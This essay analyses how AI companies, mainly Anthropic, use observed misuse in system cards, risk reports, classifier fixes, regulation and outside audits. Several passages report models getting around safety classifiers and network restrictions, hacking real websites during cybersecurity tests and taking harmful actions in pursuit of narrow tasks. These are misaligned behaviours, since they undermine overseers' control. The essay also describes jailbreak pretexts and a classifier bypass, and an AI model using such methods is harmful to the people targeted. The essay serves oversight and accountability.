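Anthropic could estimate *d* by having testers open accounts and imitate known misuse without telling the investigators. OpenAI already lists a related measure in its framework, how easily red-teamers can create accounts without detection. If Anthropic's investigators found 12 of 20 planted cases on Fable, the estimated detection rate would be about 60%, and they would almost certainly notice at least one of ten similar real cases. The estimate would be less reliable for methods the testers hadn't imitated.

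## What system cards and risk reports include

A misuse case that doesn't change a threshold could still change a company's assessment of a particular model. Anthropic could report the new assessment in that model's system card or in its next risk report. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers publish a risk report at least every six months.

Observed misuse is more likely to shape a risk report than a system card, because a risk report follows months of use and a system card comes out when the new model has hardly any public users.

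### The tests closest to misuse

Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, for Opus 5 on 24 July, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The current version, described on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, has its own later card.

The simplest misuse test sends the model one harmful request and grades the answer. Others continue for several turns, so the tester can offer a pretext after the model refuses. Tests of agents give the model a coding tool or control of a computer and ask it to do something malicious. Another test measures whether the model can run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic runs this test on the finished model to see if it refuses, and on a helpful-only version to see if it could do the job. An automated audit also scores the model's behaviour, including how readily it cooperates with misuse.

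| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Similar to earlier models | High rate of harmless answers to single requests; longer conversations in line with Opus 4.8 | Bad answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent models; longer conversations about as good as Mythos 5 |
| Malicious coding and computer use | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | As good as Opus 4.8 or better | Refusal rates comparable to recent models |
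| Cooperation with misuse in the audit | Low, similar to Opus 4.8 | Lowest of any model tested | Somewhat higher than Opus 5 |

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which was released five weeks earlier. This is uncomfortable because the ransom and espionage groups of 2025 both told Claude that they were doing legitimate security work. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose extra classifiers may catch some of these requests, so the result describes the model's own judgment rather than the whole system.

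Both of the later models handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt. Those instructions do little about misuse by customers who build their own products on the API and write their own system prompts, such as the dating-app studio whose prompt told Claude to stay in character. Scores without Anthropic's prompt better indicate what these customers can get from the models.

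The influence test gave the least clear result. Anthropic judged the helpful-only version of Opus 5 to be well below the level needed to run an operation alone. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for a harmful manipulation threshold in Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic called this score inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets are simulated people.

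Enforcement data could help here, since some of the influence operations Anthropic has banned reached real readers. Investigators could compare what those campaigns published with how people responded. The evidence would be rough, because a post can get thousands of likes without changing anyone's mind, but it would at least involve human targets.

### Traces of real use in the cards

In all three cards, the evidence Anthropic lists for its judgments about catastrophic capabilities includes automated evaluations, uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a task), red-teaming by outside experts, and other third-party assessments, but not banned accounts.

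Anthropic counts threat intelligence, along with classifiers, a bug bounty and other measures, as a reason why the risk from known chemical and biological weapons is low but not negligible. It is reasonable for Anthropic to give itself credit for having investigators, but it is not citing anything they found here.

In the June card, Anthropic (2026) comes closer to using intelligence about attackers. It says a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, perhaps by stealing the model, but that it doesn't believe such actors are prioritising this. Investigators could well have informed that judgment. But Anthropic says it placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for novel weapons because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors.

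The September card includes a scale that Anthropic could apply to real cases. Experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 graded its help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to the rare insights of a world-leading specialist). The biology experts' median grade was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time.

Anthropic could ask the same experts to grade the banned scientists' conversations with its models. It has already made one rough assessment of this kind, estimating that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help over thousands of messages. Scores from real projects might differ from those in the staged tests, where people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. A working scientist could be better or worse at this than a red-teamer. The banned users had older models, though, so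 their conversations would show what those models contributed but provide only limited evidence of what Mythos 5.1 could add.

Anthropic clearly used real traffic in at least one test, its evaluation of the cyber classifier for the September card. Nobody had confirmed that the sampled requests were misuse, and the test measured the classifier rather than the model's refusals. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so some of its other test prompts may come from people imitating attackers.

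A system card can also report how often the model itself misbehaves in real use. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. A similar rate for customers' misuse of the previous model would be harder to interpret, because customers who misuse a model often hide what they are doing.

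Neither the Opus 5 card nor the Fable 5.1 card has a section on bans or investigations. Anthropic publishes enforcement totals on its transparency pages instead. It says it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 came from a classifier for unfamiliar material.

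The last number is more useful than most enforcement totals because it shows that the classifier finds material that matching alone would miss. It doesn't show how much material both methods miss, but it would still be worth including beside the child-safety test results in a system card.

### Tests built from production conversations

OpenAI has gone further in making test sets from real use. Its system cards from late 2025 include Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from production traffic. OpenAI introduced these tests because models were doing too well on its older ones. It built them around cases where its existing models had not responded well, and warned that the error rates don't reflect ordinary use.

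Harmful purposes are harder to spot in real conversations than in invented prompts. People who write test prompts need to know the right answer, so they tend to make the harmful purpose fairly obvious. Real users bury it among ordinary questions, change their story or never mention it. As a result, graders may not know the right answer. An email to pensioners about a charity could be fraud or fundraising, and the conversation might not show which.

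A company can test a new model on a real conversation by removing the old model's last answer and asking the new model to supply one. In the Chinese police case, for instance, Anthropic could start just before the point where Claude abandoned its refusal. This tests whether the new model has the weakness that the user exploited. But it tests only the next answer, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. If the new model refuses, a real attacker would probably try something else, so testing further requires someone to play the attacker.

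Testing a new model on conversations chosen because the old model failed can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model refuses a certain kind of request half the time, and engineers collect 100 conversations in which it complied. The old model's score on that set is zero, but if the engineers run it again, it will refuse about 50 of the requests by chance. A new model that also refuses 50 hasn't improved, but a chart comparing it with the original conversations would show a large gain. Engineers can avoid this error by rerunning the old model on the same set and comparing the new model with that result.

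Production Benchmarks are also broader than enforcement data. A difficult conversation may come from someone in distress or a curious teenager, and OpenAI may never have investigated or banned the user. The benchmarks show that real conversations can shape a card's tests, but not that a particular banned account did.

### What the risk reports cover

Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic risks, so they leave out most observed misuse. The August 2026 report has three main threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company's usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and fraud make up 26 of the 44 cases in the September threat report, and none of them is among the main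 threat models.

Leaving out romance scams seems fine, but leaving out cyberattacks is harder to defend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls it odd "even now". A single intrusion may not be catastrophic, but Anthropic considers cyber abilities dangerous enough to put extra classifiers on its best models.

In the August report, Anthropic does discuss one kind of misuse, covert distillation, because a copied model could have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This makes the misuse part of an argument about risk, which the ban notices in a threat report don't contain.

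Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed the danger of speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. In June, Anthropic cited that section as the motivation for new Fable 5 classifiers that detect work on frontier AI development. It noted that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms, and that classifiers would stop the developers most willing to ignore those terms. It described a type of misuse but cited no particular case.

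Risk documents can also include evidence of misuse from tests. In February, Anthropic published a separate report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the report's finding, from newly developed evaluations, that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, including knowingly giving small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts.

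### Why two ratings rose

In August, Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The better-known change concerned misaligned AI. Anthropic had found that models in cybersecurity tests may have reached the real internet, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Thezvi says that 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access and that these included three incidents of hacking real websites. These were serious failures, but they occurred during tests and did not involve misuse by customers.

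The other change, on known chemical and biological weapons, came from a safeguard failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not cover some traffic until April 2026. Thezvi explains that traffic from contractors who gave feedback on the models carried an "internal use" flag, which kept the classifiers from running. About 50,000 people were involved.

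Anthropic wrote its February risk report while a protection it had relied on was missing for some users. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that discovering this gap led the company to revise the earlier rating retroactively. This is good evidence that Anthropic will change a rating because of something it learns about a deployed system. The revision didn't depend on anyone having misused the model.

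Anthropic also disclosed that a small number of contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. This is closer to observed misuse, because the contractors deliberately got access they shouldn't have had. The incident mattered to the risk assessment but did not raise the rating.

The risk labels are coarse. The summary in Anthropic's June system card calls the overall alignment risk "low", while a more detailed passage calls it "very low", and thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates the levels. A misuse case could therefore make Anthropic more worried without changing the published label.

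### How a case could change the estimate

Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons gives a clearer idea of where observed misuse could fit. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic considers the chance that a well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, the chance that it succeeds, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes. With *n* similar groups, a simple version is:

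risk per decade ≈ n × P(attempt) × P(success) × P(use)

Anthropic's ranges are 1–10% for the chance that each group makes an attempt, 1–10% for success and 5–20% for use per decade. It considers a total of 1 in 50 per decade to be on the high side and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the ranges together for ten groups gives exactly those two figures, so Anthropic may have assumed ten groups.

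Threat intelligence mainly affects the estimated chance of an attempt. Suppose investigators found strong signs of a weapons programme and raised that estimate for one group from 10% to 50%. With the high-end figures for everything else, the total would rise from 2% to 2.8% per decade. That is a substantial increase from a single investigation, but Anthropic might reasonably call both figures "low".

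The five published biology cases wouldn't justify such a jump, since Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They could still change the estimate slightly, because they show that researchers at military institutes want this kind of help and know how to hide their location. Publishing the old and new estimates would let readers see that change even if both are described as "low".

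Misuse cases could also reveal how people get past the safeguards. Thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, Anthropic currently learns more about its biology classifiers from official testers than from banned users. That may be because few people seek help with weapons, or because those who succeed are harder to find.

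The report gives detailed figures on detecting bad behaviour by Anthropic's models when staff use them. Two AI monitors flag suspicious actions, and a second stage for each filters out false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. The second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Readers need equivalent figures for customer misuse to interpret the near-absence of Fable and Mythos cases from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), because those figures would show the detection rate.

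### The timing problem

A system card published at launch can draw only on misuse of earlier models, because only a small group has used the new one. It is reasonable for Anthropic to rely on tests at that point, since what criminals did with a weaker model may be a poor guide to what they will try next. New abilities can also create new kinds of misuse, which expert red-teamers might think of before criminals do.

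Still, attackers' methods often work on later models too. Claiming to be doing authorised security testing worked on Claude in two operations in 2025, and splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces has worked on several companies' models. Engineers could test new models against both methods before launch. To justify these tests, they would only need to assume that someone might try the methods again.

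Companies can also update a card after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 June, two days after launch. Most changes were small corrections, but the company also rewrote the description of its safeguards against frontier AI development because it had changed how they worked. It could likewise add a section on observed misuse after a month or two of public use.

The risk judgment in the Opus 5 card went out of date within weeks. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the cybersecurity test transcripts and stopped those tests the same day. It published the card the next day, rating overall alignment risk "very low". Three weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. One day was probably too short to reassess the risk, but a dated note later added to the card would have shown readers that the judgment had changed.

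Risk reports are also delayed. Since July, Anthropic has allowed itself to assess risks as of a set date before publication, so that staff don't have to rush their analysis of recent changes. The August report, published on the 14th, covers the period up to 15 July. Because Anthropic publishes a report every six months, it might not discuss a misuse case from late July until February 2027.

Anthropic doesn't treat the cut-off as absolute. In August it included cybersecurity incidents that it began reviewing after 15 July, and it disclosed a training-data mistake that it also found after that date. It could make the same exception for an important misuse case. Most of the biology cases wouldn't have needed one, because Anthropic had found the activity or banned the accounts in May, early enough to consider them for both the Fable 5 card and the August rating. Anthropic would complete the fifth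 step of the test by stating whether these cases affected either judgment, even if they didn't.

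## What outsiders can check

No law clearly requires Anthropic to tell the public whether misuse by a banned account led it to change a risk rating. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to regulators in the European Union and California, and New York will add a similar requirement in January 2027. But most observed misuse is too minor to fall under these rules, and only the European rules come close to requiring developers to explain what they changed afterwards.

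### Legal and voluntary duties

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A July 2025 Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

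California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI.

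| | Reporting incidents | Monitoring after release | Updating risk assessments | Proof that an incident changed a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Required | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, and after incidents that undermine the assessment | Partly: the company must report the cause and its response |
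| California | To the state's emergency services office, within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | No general duty | With each new or substantially changed model | No |
| New York | To the state, within 72 hours | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |
| White House Accord | No duty to report to outsiders | Internal controls during deployment | Not stated | No, but staff and a board committee should check that the company fixes problems |

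The European Code has the most extensive requirements. A company's incident report has to cover the chain of events, the root cause (including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed) and what the company has done or plans to do about it. If an incident materially undermines the company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must also revise the model's risk assessment and attach a changelog explaining why.

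If the scammer in the phishing case had somehow caused serious harm, the company would have to tell the AI Office that a fictional pretext got past its safeguards and that it was retraining the classifier. The report would cover the misuse, the diagnosis and the change, and possibly the new risk assessment. The incident rules don't specifically require the company to report the classifier's catch rate before and after the fix. The public would see at most a summary of the risk assessment, so the AI Office could be the only outsider to read the full account produced under the Code.

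California's threshold is much higher. Misuse by customers generally has to be reported only if it causes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 2025 ransom and espionage operations would probably not have qualified. When an incident qualifies, the company has to give the date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to name a fix.

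California also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days. A company that changed a capability threshold because of a misuse case would therefore have to give a public reason, but that reason could be very short. Anthropic's explanation that a revised threshold better tracks "the threat model of concern" might well be enough.

### Auditors by the end of December

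The Accord's rules on fixing problems are the part that most resembles feedback. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the issues it identifies. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

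A banned account that exposed a weak cyber classifier could easily count as an identified issue, and the internal team would then have to check that someone had dealt with it. Romance scams and influence operations fit the listed risks less well.

The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) lists the new ones in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

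The auditors may also spend most of their time on issues other than misuse by customers. The controls in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* cover the alignment of models and keeping them out of computer systems they shouldn't enter. These controls address failures by the model, so an auditor could examine them thoroughly without reviewing any banned customer's file.

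Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Schellman sells this kind of audit, so Desai has an interest in stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. A favourable report on how many test prompts a classifier blocks wouldn't show whether misuse cases had ever improved it.

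Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That seems a little harsh now that the companies have agreed to hire auditors, but they choose and pay those auditors themselves.

An auditor's findings also depend on what staff wrote down at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that even under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, oversight would begin too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. If a company bans six accounts for misuse and retrains a classifier in the same month, staff may sincerely believe a year later that the bans led to the retraining, even if they didn't. A note the engineer wrote when ordering the retraining would be far better evidence.

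With such notes, the audit could take fairly little work. Suppose an auditor draws 50 misuse cases at random from a year of investigations and looks in each for a dated diagnosis and a resulting change to a safeguard. If 30 cases have both, the true share for the year is probably between about 46% and 74%. The company could publish that range without revealing anything about a particular case. It shouldn't aim for 100%, because many bans expose no weakness that needs fixing.

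### Promises to governments

When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 in June, it made commitments to the US government on misuse that go beyond what the Accord or the state laws require. It said it would quickly investigate any significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns it identifies and notify the appropriate officials. It also said it would share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them independently, and give government partners its threat reports before publication.

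If Anthropic keeps this promise, government testers could compare a safeguard with the one that replaced it after a misuse case. That would be the best available check on whether a fix works. But Anthropic set no deadline for notifying officials, didn't define "significant" and didn't promise that anyone would publish the test results. For the Fable 5 fix, readers have only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI's testers thought.

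The June episode may also make companies more reluctant to share information. The government learned of one bypass, which Anthropic considers minor, and its response took two models offline. A company that expects the same reaction has a reason to interpret "significant" narrowly. An agreed severity scale could help if officials also accept it. The government's framework for reviewing advanced models was still confidential in September, so outsiders could not know how it would treat a report of misuse.

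OpenAI made a comparable disclosure in September 2025, when it reported that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. As with the Amazon technique, testers found these vulnerabilities, rather than OpenAI learning of them from observed misuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That could help one company fix a weakness that another found first, but it doesn't give the public anything to check.

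### What METR saw

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, has had better access to Anthropic's risk assessments than most outsiders. In October 2026 it reviewed the section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

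They had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The finding was about catching models that misbehave, not customers who misuse them. It would be a stretch to conclude from it that Anthropic's threat investigators are also worse than they look, because they do a different job with different data. It is still a reason to be careful with public accounts of misuse, because they come from the same company and no comparable reviewer has checked them against the private files.

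Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. The veto is still a problem because readers can't know whether a harsher review went unpublished. Anthropic did let a fairly critical one through, which is some reassurance.

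METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It received a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with enough access can therefore question a company's judgement about a threshold, and could also question a claim that misuse had no bearing on one.

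METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. If four competitors can show an outsider how their own agents might go wrong, they could probably also show how they handle banned accounts, although customer conversations raise privacy problems that internal logs mostly don't.

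Preparing for an outside review can reveal mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins by its models that it reported in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

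Misuse won't necessarily get the same scrutiny under Anthropic's own policy. Under rules adopted in 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, can request outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Reviewers may divide up the report, as long as each part of the unredacted text has at least one reviewer, and the public version must show where Anthropic removed material. These rules are sensible, but the risk reports leave out most observed misuse, so reviewers could learn little about it even from a full report.

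Scorecards of AI companies, such as Stanford's transparency project and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and information sharing, depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Neither is designed to trace a misuse case through to a changed safeguard. A company can look better by describing a process for handling misuse, even if the process never changes anything.

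### How much secrecy is justified

Some secrecy is reasonable. If a company explains that its scam classifier judged each message separately, scammers learn to spread their requests over several messages. The trick may also work on a competitor's model that still has the same flaw.

Software companies face a similar problem, and many security researchers handle it by reporting a flaw privately, giving the maker time to fix it (often 90 days) and then publishing the details. This works less well for classifiers because a good software patch usually removes the flaw, while retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed, as in the *Rapid Response* experiments. A detailed description of an attack could therefore still help attackers long after the company announces a fix.

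Publishing details can also hurt people or spoil an investigation. Some bans are mistakes, so a published case could describe someone who did nothing wrong. An espionage group that learns which payment detail linked its accounts will change that detail next time.

These reasons for secrecy are strong for a suspect's identity, the signals used to detect an account and the exact wording of a jailbreak. They are much weaker for the date of a fix, its measured effect or the statement that a case left a risk rating unchanged. The company in the phishing example could withhold everything about the scammer and still say that it had retrained its classifier on requests framed as fiction.

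Companies' threat reports tend to describe attacks in more detail than safeguards. This is partly justified, because other companies and security teams can use a description of an attack to protect themselves, while a description of a safeguard mostly helps people who want to get past it. That justifies leaving out how a classifier works, but not really whether the company changed it.

Anthropic has been more open about its own testing failures than about misuse. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after Anthropic reported the break-ins, describes some of the changes the company had made since. It attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This was probably easier to disclose than a misuse case, because describing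 a misconfigured test environment doesn't give criminals a method to copy. Even so, the post names causes as well as changes, which most threat reports don't.

Over time, secrecy also gives companies less reason to keep paying for real changes. If outsiders can't tell a real change from a stock phrase, such as Google's repeated sentence about strengthening "the model itself", a company that does the work gets no more credit than one that only claims to.

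Letting an auditor or regulator see the private details and publish a conclusion would avoid much of this conflict. This would work only if the auditor could look at misuse cases, report unfavorable findings and say what it wasn't allowed to see, as METR could in November.

### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could also publish more without describing any attack. Anthropic did some of this for the Fable 5 fix when it published the dates and a block rate of over 99% but not the prompts.

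**Time from detection to fix** is the simplest figure, but a company can make itself look faster by counting only the cases it has finished. Suppose it finds ten weaknesses, fixes eight in an average of five days, and still hasn't fixed the other two after three months. Reporting an average of five days would be true but misleading. The company should also report how many cases are still open, and whether it counts from when the misuse began, when someone noticed it or when an engineer confirmed the cause.

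**Block rates before and after** a fix are the most informative, because they measure its effect directly. Anthropic published only the later rate for Fable 5. The earlier rate was presumably low, since the technique worked, but a jailbreak that succeeds one time in three is less serious than one that succeeds every time. Anthropic also didn't publish the block rate for altered versions of the technique or the false positive rate, and both would have helped. The rate for altered versions might encourage attackers slightly by showing that persistence can work, but Anthropic could have withheld it until the next update. Publishing the false positive rate carries much less of that risk, and Anthropic has already published similar figures for other classifiers.

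**Repeat-offence rates** are easy to misread because they depend on how many returning users the company detects. A company might ban 100 people in each of two years and have 40 of them come back each time. If it recognises 10 of the returning users in the first year and, with better detection, 30 in the second, the published rate triples from 10% to 30% even though the true rate is 40% in both years. A fall in the published rate would be just as ambiguous. The figure means little without an estimate of how many returning users the company misses, which the company could get by having testers open new accounts after a ban. The rate also measures account monitoring much better than it measures classifiers or refusal training.

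**Dated rule changes** would be easy to publish and fairly safe. Anthropic already keeps a changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy and could keep a similar one for its classifiers' constitutions. An entry might read: "12 March: added requests framed as fiction. Reason: misuse investigation." Attackers would learn that the company knows about fictional pretexts, but most of them probably assume that already.

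The stated reason would be the most valuable part of the entry. A company could sort its changes by what prompted them, such as observed misuse, red-teaming, reports from outsiders or complaints about false positives. If giving the reason for each change seemed too revealing, it could publish yearly totals for each category. For example, a company might report that it made 40 classifier updates in a year and traced six of them to banned accounts. An auditor could then check those six against the engineers' notes.
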